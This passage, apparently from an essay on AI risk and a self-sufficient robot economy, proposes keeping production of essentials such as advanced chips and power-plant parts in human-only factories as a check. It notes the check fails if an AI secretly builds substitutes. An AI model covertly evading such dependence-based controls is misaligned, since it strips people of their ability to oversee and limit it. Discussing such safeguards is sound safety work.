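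For people who take that chance seriously, the point at which a robot economy becomes self-sufficient matters more than any particular doubling time. They could delay that point by keeping production of some essential supplies, such as advanced chips or replacement parts for power plants, in factories that only people can run. This would slow the growth of output, and it would work only if the AI could not secretly build substitutes.
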